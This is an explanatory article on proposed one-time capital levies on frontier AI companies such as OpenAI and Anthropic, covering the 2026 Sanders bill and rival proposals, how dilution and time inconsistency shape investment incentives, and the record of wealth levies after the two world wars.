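# One-time capital levies on frontier AI companies and their effects on incentives

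## What a one-time capital levy is, and what has been proposed for AI companies

A capital levy is a tax on existing wealth that the government says it will impose only once. Under a 10% levy, a person with $100 million in assets would owe $10 million whether those assets made or lost money that year, because the tax is based on what the person owns on a given date. Governments have mostly used such levies after wars to pay off debt. In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would apply the idea to AI by requiring the largest AI companies to each hand over half their shares.

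Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), train the most capable general AI models. They are unusual targets for a levy because much of their value rests on guesses about the future, and much of their spending goes on things that nobody can resell. A levy could also change how carefully they build systems that some of their own staff consider dangerous. Much of its effect would depend on whether the companies expect it and whether they believe it will be repeated.

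### Neighbouring policies

An annual wealth tax has the same base as a capital levy but is charged every year. At 1%, it would take $1 million from the $100 million fortune in the first year and about $9.6 million over ten years if the assets never grew, so the two taxes can raise similar totals. But an annual tax also applies to wealth the owner makes later, which a levy that really happens only once would leave untaxed.

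A windfall tax falls on profits or gains above a normal return. If lawmakers set the normal return at 8%, a $100 million business that earns $15 million has $7 million of excess profit, and a 50% windfall tax takes $3.5 million of it. A business that makes a loss pays nothing. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it. But they add that today's tax system has trouble taxing such profits and that real revenue from AI companies may be years away.

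In a nationalisation, the state takes over a company, or a controlling part of it, usually with compensation. A levy takes a fraction of the company without compensation, though a 50% levy in voting shares comes close to nationalisation. A state can also buy or negotiate for a stake, in which case the company gets something in return and can, at least formally, refuse. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz count more than twenty companies in which President Trump has bought stakes with public money during his second term.

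Opponents of a levy often call it expropriation, which ordinarily means a state taking property without full compensation. Economists also apply the word to any tax that takes the returns on an investment once it is sunk, meaning the investor can no longer get the money back. A training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, is a sunk investment because the company can't resell the electricity it used, as it could an office building.

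### Who bears the levy

A share is a part of a company's ownership, so someone who holds 10 of a company's 100 shares owns a tenth of it. If a 10% levy falls on owners, a founder whose $100 million is all in shares personally owes $10 million, and must raise it by selling shares, borrowing, or persuading the company to pay a dividend. The company may keep all its cash and computers. Foreign investors may escape the levy, since a government can usually tax only people within its jurisdiction.

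If the company itself owes the levy and pays in cash, the $10 million comes out of its money for chips and salaries, which sets back its plans. The shareholders, including foreign ones, still bear the cost, because they own a company with $10 million less cash.

A company can also pay in new shares instead of cash. This reduces the percentage of the company that each existing owner holds, which investors call dilution. The American Action Forum works through the 50% case in *An End to AI Competition?*. A company with 100 shares outstanding creates 100 new ones for the Treasury, rather than handing over 50 existing ones, which brings the total to 200. Someone who held 10 shares still holds 10, but they are now 5% of the company instead of 10%.

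To give the state a fraction t of itself, a company with N shares must issue N × t / (1 − t) new ones, so a 10% levy requires about 11 new shares for every 100 old ones. If the company was worth $100 million and the transfer doesn't change its prospects, the old owners' holdings fall to $90 million under a 10% levy and to $50 million under a 50% levy. Much of the argument is about whether the transfer would change those prospects. Bearer-Friend and Polcz favour such a tax in *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025) and expect shareholders to bear most of it, but concede in a footnote that it may affect the company's future access to capital.

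Most proposals would put the shares the state takes into a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a government owns on the public's behalf. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, there are 100 major funds in 67 countries, with over $15 trillion between them. The best-known American one, the Alaska Permanent Fund, grew out of the state's oil revenues and pays residents a yearly dividend. The dividend fluctuates; it was $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

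### The companies

Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, put OpenAI's value at $850 billion in June 2026. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November. The Associated Press, in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026), reported that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, and that the first day's closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating" (December 2026). That implies a value of nearly $2.2 trillion. Half of Anthropic was therefore worth some $200 billion more in early December than two weeks earlier, so the date of a levy could greatly affect how much it takes.

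The Next Web reported in "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (November 2026) that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A company with losses that large owes little or no income tax. It also must keep raising money from investors or lenders, who will want to know what share of the company the state may later claim.

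The industry is also concentrated. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) observe in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a handful of companies dominate the world market because training a frontier model costs so much. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are a short drive south, though the companies' data centres are more scattered. A federal levy can therefore cover most American frontier companies, and a California levy can cover many of their owners, which makes the state's Proposition 40, on billionaires' wealth, relevant here.

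### The proposals

The earliest well-known proposal came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) suggested that companies above a certain valuation pay 2.5% of their market value every year, in shares, into an American Equity Fund. Landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value every year in dollars, and every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution. This is an annual wealth tax that would reduce shareholders' stakes gradually. Other things being equal, a shareholder who never bought or sold shares would lose half of their original percentage in about 28 years. Altman also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the rate, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money.

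Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed something closer to a true levy in their 2025 article. Companies that make generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) would pay a tax in shares, without giving the public control. The article sets no rate. In *Taxing Generative AI*, an interview with Tax Notes, Bearer-Friend used 10% as an illustration and described the tax as one-time, except that it would also apply to any new shares a company issues.

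In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic has suggested national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. Sanders cites both proposals as support for the Senate bill. This overstates the companies' support, because the passages he quotes describe a fund and its purpose but don't commit either company to a compulsory tax.

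President Trump said on 5 June 2026 that the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), the plan being discussed was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public fund, and Anthropic was not taking part. Stan noted that no legal mechanism for the plan existed. Trump and Altman later indicated that any such scheme would be voluntary, which would make it a gift or a bargain rather than a levy. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such a scheme corruption, and warn that this administration or the next could unwind a stake that rests only on a contract. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want the state as a part-owner to protect them against regulation, Chinese competition and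 their own trouble making a profit.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. A 5% yearly dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Of all these proposals, only this one and Bearer-Friend and Polcz's are one-time levies. Under both, a company that issues more shares owes tax again on the new ones. AI companies issue shares constantly, to raise money and to pay staff, so they would keep owing tax after the first payment.

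Most of the rival plans would tax activity every year. A House bill from Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would charge AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens (the small units of data a model processes) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater, with rates that rise as unemployment rises. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, discusses it alongside tax proposals from Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren and a 3% revenue tax that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested.

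Sanders's bill has made little progress. In mid-August, the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 (2026) listed one sponsor and no action since the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the same day. There are no known reports of progress since September. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders will probably have to reintroduce it.

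### The reasons supporters give

Supporters point out that companies trained their models on books, code, photographs and conversations that other people made, mostly without asking. Sanders concludes that AI is a public resource whose owners should include the public. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue for a tax instead of a lawsuit or a licence. A copyright case connects one plaintiff with one defendant, and even Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement centred on about half a million authors. Nobody could list everyone whose Reddit posts ended up in a training set, but a tax can compensate the whole population without such a list.

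A second argument is that the gains could be shared very unequally. Growiec and colleagues observe that labour is spread fairly evenly because everyone has one brain, whereas people can accumulate and inherit capital without limit. They cite US estimates of the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything): 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of public stock. If AI moves income from wages to shares, income will become more unequal, closer to the distribution of stock ownership.

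That shift would also reduce federal tax revenue. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026). A government that relies so heavily on taxing wages has reason to look for another tax base before wages shrink, and a tax paid in shares reaches companies that have no profits yet.

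Some supporters care as much about control as about money. Sanders, for example, wants the public to be able to use the fund's votes to slow AI down. A levy also has a procedural advantage, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, because Congress can pass major tax legislation by simple majority, while a filibuster can block most other bills.

### The reasons opponents give

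The most common objection is that a levy would slow innovation. The American Action Forum expects political favour, rather than merit, to decide which technologies get capital, and expects companies to use the government's board seats to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. It also worries that having one owner with seats at every AI company would lead the companies to coordinate, even though the bill forbids coordination. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would have every incentive to make sure these companies never fail. The bill bars the fund from using its own money for rescues but does not stop Congress from finding other money. Policy analysts told The Center Square that American companies would fall behind foreign rivals and that work would move offshore.

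Other objections are more practical. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, asks how anyone would separate the AI business of a company like Amazon or Microsoft from the rest of it, and notes that dilution would also lower the value of the pension funds and retirement accounts of the people the bill is meant to help. Another objection is that countries usually set up sovereign wealth funds to invest a surplus, while the United States is in debt.

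Gordon and Patel share much of the supporters' worry but reject the remedy. They cite projections in which growth from AI reduces projected federal debt by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP over three decades, but debt still rises well above today's level. They think that taxing all income from capital at rates closer to those on wages would change that outlook, while a tax on AI companies alone might convince voters that Congress had solved the problem when it had done little to address it.

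## Why a surprise levy and an expected levy have different effects

In theory, an unexpected capital levy is one of the least harmful taxes a government can impose. The economist Michael Keen explained why in a 2013 post on the International Monetary Fund's blog. In his example, someone leaves $40 on the kitchen table overnight and wakes up to find $30 and a note from the government, which has taken the other $10 as tax. This is infuriating, but nothing the owner does now can reduce the tax.

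Suppose an AI company spends $100 million training a model, and the government then announces, without warning, a levy of half the company's value as of last Tuesday. The model already exists, so the levy can't change the decision to train it. It also gives the owners no reason to use the model less, because switching it off now wouldn't reduce the amount owed, which depends on last Tuesday's value. Economists call such a tax non-distorting, because it takes money without changing which activities are worth doing.

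People still react to being poorer, and Keen notes that they may work a bit more or save a bit less. But any other tax that raised the same amount would leave them even worse off, because it would also make some activity, such as working, less rewarding.

*A Capital Levy and a Levy on War Wealth* (Pigou, 1920) compared a single levy with a permanent income tax while Britain was debating how to pay off its debt from the First World War. A single levy of twice a person's yearly income is worth about as much to the state as a permanent income tax of 10%. Someone who earns £1,000 would owe £2,000 once, or £100 every year. Unlike the levy, the income tax also takes a tenth of every extra pound the person goes on to earn, which weakens the reason to earn it.

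Pigou wanted the levy to pay off debt so that Parliament could cut annual taxes, and most of the expected benefit came from that cut. Senator Sanders's bill would put the shares into a fund that pays dividends rather than use them to lower other taxes. Pigou's argument therefore gives the bill less support, because it shows at most that a surprise levy doesn't harm incentives, not that it improves them. Even that conclusion assumes the taxpayer can pay without giving up its next project, which a company making large losses could not do in cash.

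### Taxing only the excess

A tax on pure excess returns should not deter investment even when investors expect it. Gordon and Patel make this point about true windfalls. For example, suppose a project costs 100 and returns 130 a year later. Investors could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk, so they need 110 and the remaining 20 is excess. A 50% tax on the excess takes 10 and leaves them with 120. Even a 90% tax leaves 112, so the project still goes ahead.

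Investors needed 110 to make the project worthwhile, and its total value is 130. A 50% levy on that value takes 65, which is the entire excess of 20 plus 45 of the 110 they needed. If investors are certain that a levy is coming, they will abandon this project at any rate above about 15%.

A levy on share value can't separate the owners' investment from their gain, because a share price doesn't show how much they invested. A 50% levy takes $65 million from a company worth $130 million whether its investors put in $20 million or $120 million.

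Risk makes the excess even harder to measure. Suppose investors who need a 10% return put 100 into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail, and the tenth is worth 1,200. The survivor seems to have earned an excess of 1,090, but the investors needed 1,100 back on the 1,000 they spent in total, so their true excess is only 100. A 50% tax on the survivor's apparent excess would take 545 and leave them with 655, well below what they spent. A government could avoid this by refunding part of the losses on the failures, but a levy on the biggest AI companies applies only to the survivors.

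### Why investors doubt the promise

In Keen's story, the government's note ends with a promise never to do it again. The owner may not believe this and may leave no cash on the table that night. Keen concludes that a levy avoids distorting behavior only if people did not anticipate it and are certain it will not happen again.

Companies have good reason to doubt a promise that the levy will not be repeated, because the argument for the first levy applies just as well to a second. By next year, they will have trained new models, which they also cannot untrain. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this problem occurs throughout economic policy. Economists call it time inconsistency because the policy that was best to promise is no longer the best one when it has to be carried out.

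"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and says it won't pay for dams. But people know that once the houses are standing, it will make sense to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams. Another example, patents, is closer to AI. Once an inventor has produced a new drug, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, so a government that considered only the present would never honour a patent. Few people would recommend that, because they can see that it would lead to fewer inventions.

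The mathematics is short. Let x be the amount people invest in the first period, L the levy the government sets in the second, and S the welfare of society. A government that chooses L after the investment treats x as fixed, and raises the levy until

effect of L on S, with x fixed = 0.

A government that had to choose before the investment would use a different condition:

effect of L on S, with x fixed + (effect of L on x) × (effect of x on S) = 0.

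The extra term in the earlier government's calculation is the damage done when investors expect the levy and hold back. The later government leaves it out because the investment has already happened. The two governments choose the same levy only if expecting it doesn't change investment, or if investment doesn't matter to society. Kydland and Prescott stress that the later government need not be short-sighted. It may weigh the entire future correctly, but nothing makes it consider how its choice affected people who were trying to predict it.

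Fischer (1980) applied the idea to capital taxes in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*. Households decide how much to save in the first period, and in the second the government taxes capital or labour to pay for a public good. If the government could bind itself in advance, it would promise not to tax capital at all. The university lecture notes *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency* solve the case where it can't by starting with the second period. By then the savings already exist, while a tax on wages would still discourage work, so the government taxes capital and not wages. Households foresee this and save less.

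The government in this model wants only what is best for its citizens. Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government*, points out that the problem arises even with such a government and even when everyone has perfect foresight. It goes away if the government can pay for everything with non-distorting taxes. The problem doesn't depend on conflict between rich and poor either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, observes that Kydland and Prescott found it in a society where all households are identical.

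A government can also lose revenue when it cannot commit to a limited levy. In the example of the project that returns 130, a government that could bind itself to a levy of 15% would collect 19.5, and the project would go ahead. If investors instead expect the government to take half, they will not fund the project, and the government will collect nothing.

Barro and Chari (2024), in *Taxation of Capital*, find a weakness in much of the theory of optimal taxation. In many models, the government can tax existing capital freely on the first day, but then commits permanently to a policy. With no other restriction, it takes as much of that capital as it needs, up to 100%. But the first day is just the point at which an economist chose to start the model, and the next policymaker has the same reason to tax existing capital again. Anyone who says that Congress should levy AI companies once and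 then stop has to explain why Congress would restrain itself after this levy if it didn't before.

In 1920, Pigou conceded that no government can bind its successors, but argued that when a major party has a levy in its programme, people already fear one, and imposing it might calm them. A levy on AI companies could conceivably have the same effect, since the fear already exists. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, accepts that a levy might lower expectations of another, but notes that it could also raise them, because a government that has worked out how to value assets and collect the tax will find the next levy easier. A sovereign wealth fund with staff, board seats and a stream of dividends to voters could also make another levy more likely.

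### What an expected levy does to a project

Return to the project that costs 100 and returns 130, for investors who need 110. If a 50% levy arrives without warning after they have spent the money, they lose 65 but the project exists. Now suppose they know before they start that there is a probability p of the levy. On average they will receive

130 × (1 − 0.5p),

and they go ahead only if this is at least 110. That requires p to be no more than about 0.31, so the project dies once investors put the chance of a levy above 31%. When that happens, the government gets nothing and society loses a project that was worth having.

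Less profitable projects stop being worthwhile at a much lower chance of a levy than 31%. The break-even chance also depends heavily on the levy's rate, as the table shows for projects that cost 100.

| Project's return | Chance of a 50% levy that stops it | Chance of a 10% levy that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | above 3.6% | above 17.9% |
| 120 | above 16.7% | above 83.3% |
| 130 | above 30.8% | goes ahead even if certain |
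| 200 | above 90% | goes ahead even if certain |
| 220 or more | goes ahead even if certain | goes ahead even if certain |

An expected levy therefore mainly deters projects that were only just worth doing. Even a likely levy won't deter investors who believe that frontier AI will return many times what they put in. But if competition has already driven expected returns close to normal, a small chance of a levy is enough to deter investment. The projects in the table last only one year, and longer projects are exposed to the risk for longer.

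The calculation also assumes that the levy applies to AI but not to the investors' other options. The levies that Pigou discussed would have fallen on nearly every kind of wealth. Such a levy would also reduce the alternative investment, from 110 to 110 × (1 − 0.5p), so the AI project would still be the better investment. People could avoid the levy only by spending their money or moving it abroad. An investor who fears a levy on AI companies alone can buy shares in a railway instead. A narrow levy therefore discourages saving in general less than a broad one does, but drives more money out of the industry it targets.

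It's too late for an AI levy to come as a complete surprise. Altman proposed taking shares from large companies in 2021, and people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 did so five months after Sanders introduced the bill. The stalled bill probably has a low chance of passing, but if investors put the chance of some 50% levy at 5%, they should value the shares about 2.5% lower than they otherwise would. At a company worth $2.2 trillion, shareholders would lose about $55 billion before anyone paid any tax.

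O'Donovan mentions that a levy could regain its surprise if it taxed what people owned on a date before they had heard about it. If that date were before June 2026, Anthropic's shares would not yet have had a public price. And if the company itself owed the tax, investors who bought shares in November would share a bill based on a date when they owned none.

### Whether reputation can hold a government back

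Governments rarely seize half of an industry, even though the two-period models suggest that they should always be tempted. One explanation is that real governments face investors repeatedly. *Sustainable Plans* (Kehoe and Chari, 1989) studies a version of Fischer's model that never ends, in which investors' decisions can depend on the government's past actions. Investors may, for example, invest as long as the government has kept its word, and expect the worst after it breaks a promise. The government then keeps its promise because it wants future investment.

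To extend the example, suppose a new project worth 130 comes along every year and the government takes 15% of it, or 19.5. In any year it could take 50% instead, or 65, but then nobody would ever invest again. Taking 50% would gain the government 45.5 now and lose it 19.5 in every later year. If the government values a dollar next year at d dollars today, taking 15% every year is worth 19.5 / (1 − d) in total, which is at least 65 as long as d is 0.7 or more. A government that discounts the future at 4% a year has a d of about 0.96, so it should keep to 15%.

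Even a temporary boycott by investors can cost the government more than it gained from the levy. With the same 4% discount rate, this happens if the boycott lasts three years, but not if it lasts two. In practice, investors would probably keep investing but ask for a higher return. A published *Discussion* (1990) of the economist Barry Eichengreen's work on capital levies makes this point about government debt. Lenders who have seen one levy may demand penalty interest rates afterwards, so a levy meant to reduce the cost of a debt could increase it.

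A government may stop holding back if this year's project is large enough compared with later ones. In the example, even the patient government would take half if this year's project were more than about ten times the size of those to follow. It would also take half if it didn't expect to stay in office long enough. Suppose it sees a 30% chance each year of losing office, and doesn't care what its successors collect. A dollar next year is then worth only about 67 cents to it, which is just low enough to make taking half the better choice. Even for a government that expects to last, the threat of lost investment has limits. In *Sustainable plans and debt*, a companion paper that lets the government default on its debts, Chari and Kehoe find that such a threat cannot always sustain the policy a government would have chosen if it could bind itself.

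A government could gain a lot from a levy on AI companies. Half of OpenAI at its June value and half of Anthropic at its early-December value come to about $1.5 trillion, nearly four times what the federal government expects from corporate taxes in 2026. But a loss of investor confidence would hurt the companies almost at once, because they constantly need new money. Unlike an oil field, which can produce for decades after a government takes half of it, a frontier model falls behind its rivals within months unless someone pays for the next one.

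That protection depends on the companies continuing to need investors. If AI systems became profitable enough to pay for their own successors, a government could take a large share without much fear of an investor boycott, and would be most tempted to do so then. Investors can foresee this, so the restraint they observe today is weak evidence of how a government would behave after the kind of success they are betting on.

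Elections also weaken the restraint. A US president can win only two terms, and every House seat is up for election every two years. The politicians who pass a levy could hand out its first dividends themselves. The harm would come later, when some models would not be trained, and voters would not know what they had missed. But parties outlast presidents, which gives them some reason to care about later effects, and a government that was paid in shares would lose money if talk of a second levy lowered their price.

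Voters may also hold governments back. O'Donovan doubts that democracies are as keen to tax the wealthy as the theory assumes, though he adds that attitudes may be shifting. He notes that Iceland and Ireland extended their temporary wealth taxes after the financial crisis, met a backlash and soon let them expire. Barro and Chari discuss how ownership can also restrain a government. It might be willing to default on bonds held by foreigners, but it will hesitate if the bonds trade freely and its own citizens may hold them. By the same logic, Anthropic should be a little safer from a levy now that ordinary Americans can hold its shares in their retirement accounts.

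I would not expect reputation alone to reassure investors in these companies.

### A levy tied to an event

Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, argues that a contingent levy need not reduce saving and investment afterwards, or make it harder for the government to raise money, even if nobody can guarantee that it won't recur. A contingent levy is one that people know in advance will apply if some special event occurs, such as a war that leaves the state deep in debt. His argument requires that people fully anticipate the kind of event that triggers the levy, that they can independently verify that it has happened, and that the government doesn't control whether it happens.

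Suppose investors know that a 50% levy will follow a major war, and that the chance of war is 10% a year. The project that returns 130 is then worth 123.5 to them on average, so they go ahead. If war comes and the government collects the levy, they learn nothing new about the government. The chance of a levy next year is still 10%, and they invest as before. Now suppose the government imposes the same levy for a reason investors had not foreseen. They may raise their estimate for next year from 10% to 40%, which reduces the project's value to 104, and they no longer invest in it. Most of the lasting harm from a levy comes from this change in expectations.

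Each of Eichengreen's conditions keeps the levy from changing what investors believe about the government. If they hadn't anticipated the event, the levy would surprise them. If they couldn't verify the event, they couldn't tell whether the government had kept its word. If the government could cause the event, it could collect the levy whenever it liked. Even war doesn't fully meet this last condition, because governments can start wars. Barro and Chari recall that David Ricardo wanted governments to pay for wars out of current taxes, because people who feel the cost at once are less willing to start one.

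Even a levy that meets the conditions deters some investment, because investors account for the 10% chance of it from the beginning. A project that returned only 112 would no longer be worth funding. The effect also depends on which event triggers the levy. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of returning 400 and otherwise returns 100, which still averages 130. If a 50% levy applies only after a war, and the chance of war is 10%, it costs investors 6.5 on average. If it applies only when the project returns 400, it is just as likely but costs them 20 on average, which is all of their excess return. People who invest in frontier AI are mostly paying for the chance of an enormous success, so a levy triggered by that success would cost them much more than an equally likely levy triggered by an unrelated event.

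The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2013) accepts that a levy does not distort behaviour if it comes before people can avoid it and they believe it will never return. It calls these conditions strong, but says that governments should weigh them against the risks of the alternatives, such as inflation or default. When newspapers reported this as a proposal, the IMF (2013) stated that it "emphatically does not recommend a wealth tax". In a blog post harsher than the original analysis, Keen expected any real levy to be "very distorting", because new taxes take time to pass, which lets people move or hide their assets, and because fear of the next levy discourages saving.

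Keen also worried that a surprise levy would damage the rest of the tax system. If a government will take capital without warning, it might also stop letting companies deduct the interest on old loans or the falling value of equipment they have already bought. This would matter to AI companies because data centres involve a lot of debt and equipment.

Eichengreen and Keen disagree less than it seems, because Keen is describing a levy that relies on surprise and a promise that isn't credible, while Eichengreen's contingent levy relies on neither. Eichengreen also doubted that democracies could carry out his version, because property owners would delay it. The theory predicts the direction of the damage better than its size, which depends on how far a levy changes people's expectations. The *Fiscal Monitor* describes past levies as more notable for failing to reduce debt than for destroying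 trust. O'Donovan objects that the IMF relied too heavily on Eichengreen's survey, which mostly covers the years after the First World War.

The Senate bill meets neither set of conditions. Investors have known about it since June, and its tax on new shares rules out a single payment. An act of Congress, rather than an outside event, triggers the levy, and Congress can pass another such act.

Supporters could still try to show that the circumstances are exceptional. O'Donovan thinks people will believe a levy is a one-off if its cause clearly is, as with a world war or a once-in-a-century pandemic. He contrasts this with a levy Donald Trump proposed in the late 1990s to pay off ordinary government debt, because investors could expect another such levy whenever a government overspent. The arrival of powerful AI may be a unique event, but one of the main arguments for the levy is that companies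 train their models on the public's work, and they will do that again with the next model.

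## What happened to the wealth levies that followed the two world wars

More than a dozen governments imposed capital levies during or after the two world wars, and most of the evidence on whether such levies can work comes from them. Eichengreen surveyed these levies in 1989 and concluded that they had succeeded only in cases like Japan's, where an occupying power had suspended much of normal democratic politics. He argued that in a democracy, property owners delay the levy, which gives them time to move their money abroad, and the emergency that prompted it fades before the tax arrives. Drawing on this survey, Keen wrote in *Once And For All* (2013) that capital levies had almost never raised much revenue.

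But the survey covers only one levy imposed after 1945, Japan's. O'Donovan has since examined several of the others, and Brassac (2026) has used surviving tax returns to study France's in detail in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*. Most of these later levies did better than the earlier ones.

### After the First World War

Italy's government hoped to raise 20 billion lire from a wealth levy after the First World War. Its draft of September 1919 asked for between 5% and 40% of people's wealth, due on 1 January 1920, although taxpayers could ask to pay in up to eight yearly instalments. In November the government cut the top rate to 25% and spread the payments over 30 years. In April 1920 it raised the top rate to 50% and shortened the period to 20 years for landowners and 10 for people who held mostly other assets. Kędrzyński (2023), in *Modernization of the Fiscal System*, finds no source that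 puts the final yield near the target.

The statistician Corrado Gini reported at the time that most foreign-owned wealth had left Italy by the end of 1919. The government then exempted foreign deposits in Italian banks, and the money came back almost immediately. Gini thought Italy's levy failed because nobody could value a whole country's wealth quickly enough. The economist Luigi Einaudi called the result a super-tax on income. A 25% levy spread over 30 years takes less than 1% of the original wealth each year, so most owners can pay it without selling anything.

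Germany passed its levy, the *Reichsnotopfer* or "national emergency sacrifice", at the end of 1919, more than a year after the armistice. Individuals owed 10% to 65% of their wealth and companies a flat 10%. They could pay over 30 years, or 50 for farms, and the law did not index the instalments to inflation. The government expected 70 to 90 billion marks but collected about 15 billion. According to Kędrzyński, nearly 10 billion of that arrived in 1920, when the levy supplied almost a fifth of the state's income. Wealthy Germans had moved property abroad before it could be taxed, and hyperinflation soon made the remaining instalments worthless. In 1923 the government replaced the levy with an annual wealth tax, which Germany charged until 1996.

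The Austrian and Hungarian levies raised very little, the equivalent of £3 million and £15 million respectively. Capital fled Austria, which was also heading towards hyperinflation. In Hungary, as O'Donovan recounts, large landowners and small farmers joined forces against the levy, and it was soon repealed.

Czechoslovakia prepared more thoroughly than any of these countries. By August 1919 the new state had withdrawn the old empire's banknotes, taken a census of wealth, recorded all bank deposits and frozen half of the money in them, a share it later lowered to a fifth. The levy that followed in April 1920 took 1% to 30% of individuals' wealth and 3% to 20% of companies', and individuals owed a further 5% to 40% of any wartime gains. O'Donovan reports that it raised about half of what the government expected. Kędrzyński puts it at about 60% of the planned amount and 8% of national income,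 but the national income figure is uncertain because he gives the total as £45 million in one place and $45 million in another.

Eichengreen called the Czechoslovak levy marginally successful. According to Brassac, he credited much of this to how quickly the government prepared the levy and to its promise to spend the money on founding the new state, which made a second levy seem unlikely. He also noted that the levy fell on a small ethnic German minority. This makes it an uncomfortable precedent, because a government may find it easier to tax people who have little political influence.

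Poland capped the total revenue from its 1923 levy at one billion Swiss francs, and collection was to stop once the state had received that amount. Rates ran from 1.2% to only 13%. But the levy brought in about 40% of the target, and Poland made up the shortfall with a permanent property tax, so the cap didn't stop a one-time tax from turning into an annual one.

Kędrzyński observes that the levies with the highest top rates did worst, but he compares only five. Poland's had the lowest rates of the five and still missed its target by more than half. Japan's later levy had a top rate of 90%.

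Capital left Switzerland because of a proposed levy that never took effect. The Social Democrats gathered enough signatures to force a national vote on the levy, and money moved abroad as the vote approached. In December 1922, 87% of voters rejected the proposal.

In Britain, economists debated a capital levy in the *Economic Journal* in 1918 and the Labour Party campaigned for one in 1922, but no government imposed it. The idea returned during the Second World War with support from John Maynard Keynes. O'Donovan explains that it failed again partly because an official enquiry into the national debt preferred long-term borrowing at low interest rates. Britain had also taxed war profits heavily throughout the war, its tax offices were intact, and by 1948 the highest earners faced a combined income tax rate of 97.5%. He thinks rich democracies today resemble post-war Britain more than post-war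 France or Germany, because they can usually borrow and already have working tax systems.

### After the Second World War

Governments in 1945 could make it much harder for people to hide money or move it abroad. Wartime controls on moving money across borders were still in force, and the international monetary system set up at Bretton Woods in 1944 allowed countries to keep many of them. Several governments had also just replaced their currencies. People had to bring their old banknotes to a counter to exchange them, so officials could see how much cash they held. France's finance minister kept the exchange of June 1945 off the radio until two days before it began, and ran it with 35,000 counters and 100,000 staff.

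Japan's levy of 1946–47 fell mainly on the richest 2% or 3% of the population, at rates from 25% to 90%. The government had frozen bank deposits and issued new yen in February 1946. O'Donovan reports that the levy raised more than 10% of national income in the year it was collected. Owners valued their own property, but to discourage undervaluation, the government could buy any asset at the stated price.

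Belgium took a flat 5% of the wealth people had owned on 9 October 1944, payable over seven years, and other countries borrowed its design. The levy and two taxes on war profits and collaboration were supposed to raise 63 billion Belgian francs but raised 47 billion. The Netherlands took 4% to 20% of all wealth, plus 50% to 70% of wartime gains, or 90% if the owner could not show that the gains were legitimate. It expected 5.1 billion guilders and collected 3.2 billion, two-thirds of it from the tax on gains. In 1947 Italy taxed individuals' wealth at 6% to about 62%, and roughly met its target in lire.

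Adding up each year's receipts as a share of that year's national income is a fairer measure of a levy's success than whether it met its target, because a government may have set a modest target or set it in money that later lost value. Calculated from Brassac's yearly figures, the totals are about 29% for West Germany, 22% for the Netherlands, 12% for Belgium, and 4% each for Italy and France. The Dutch levy fell short of its target by more than a third, yet it raised about five times as much, relative to the economy, as the Italian levy that met its target.

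### West Germany's fifty per cent

West Germany's *Lastenausgleich*, or equalisation of burdens, was the largest of these levies. A 1952 law took half of the wealth that people and companies had owned on 21 June 1948, when the Deutsche Mark replaced the old currency. The money went to refugees, to people who had lost homes and businesses in the war, and to public projects such as social housing. The rate was partly symbolic, since it meant that people who had kept their property would share it equally with people who had lost theirs.

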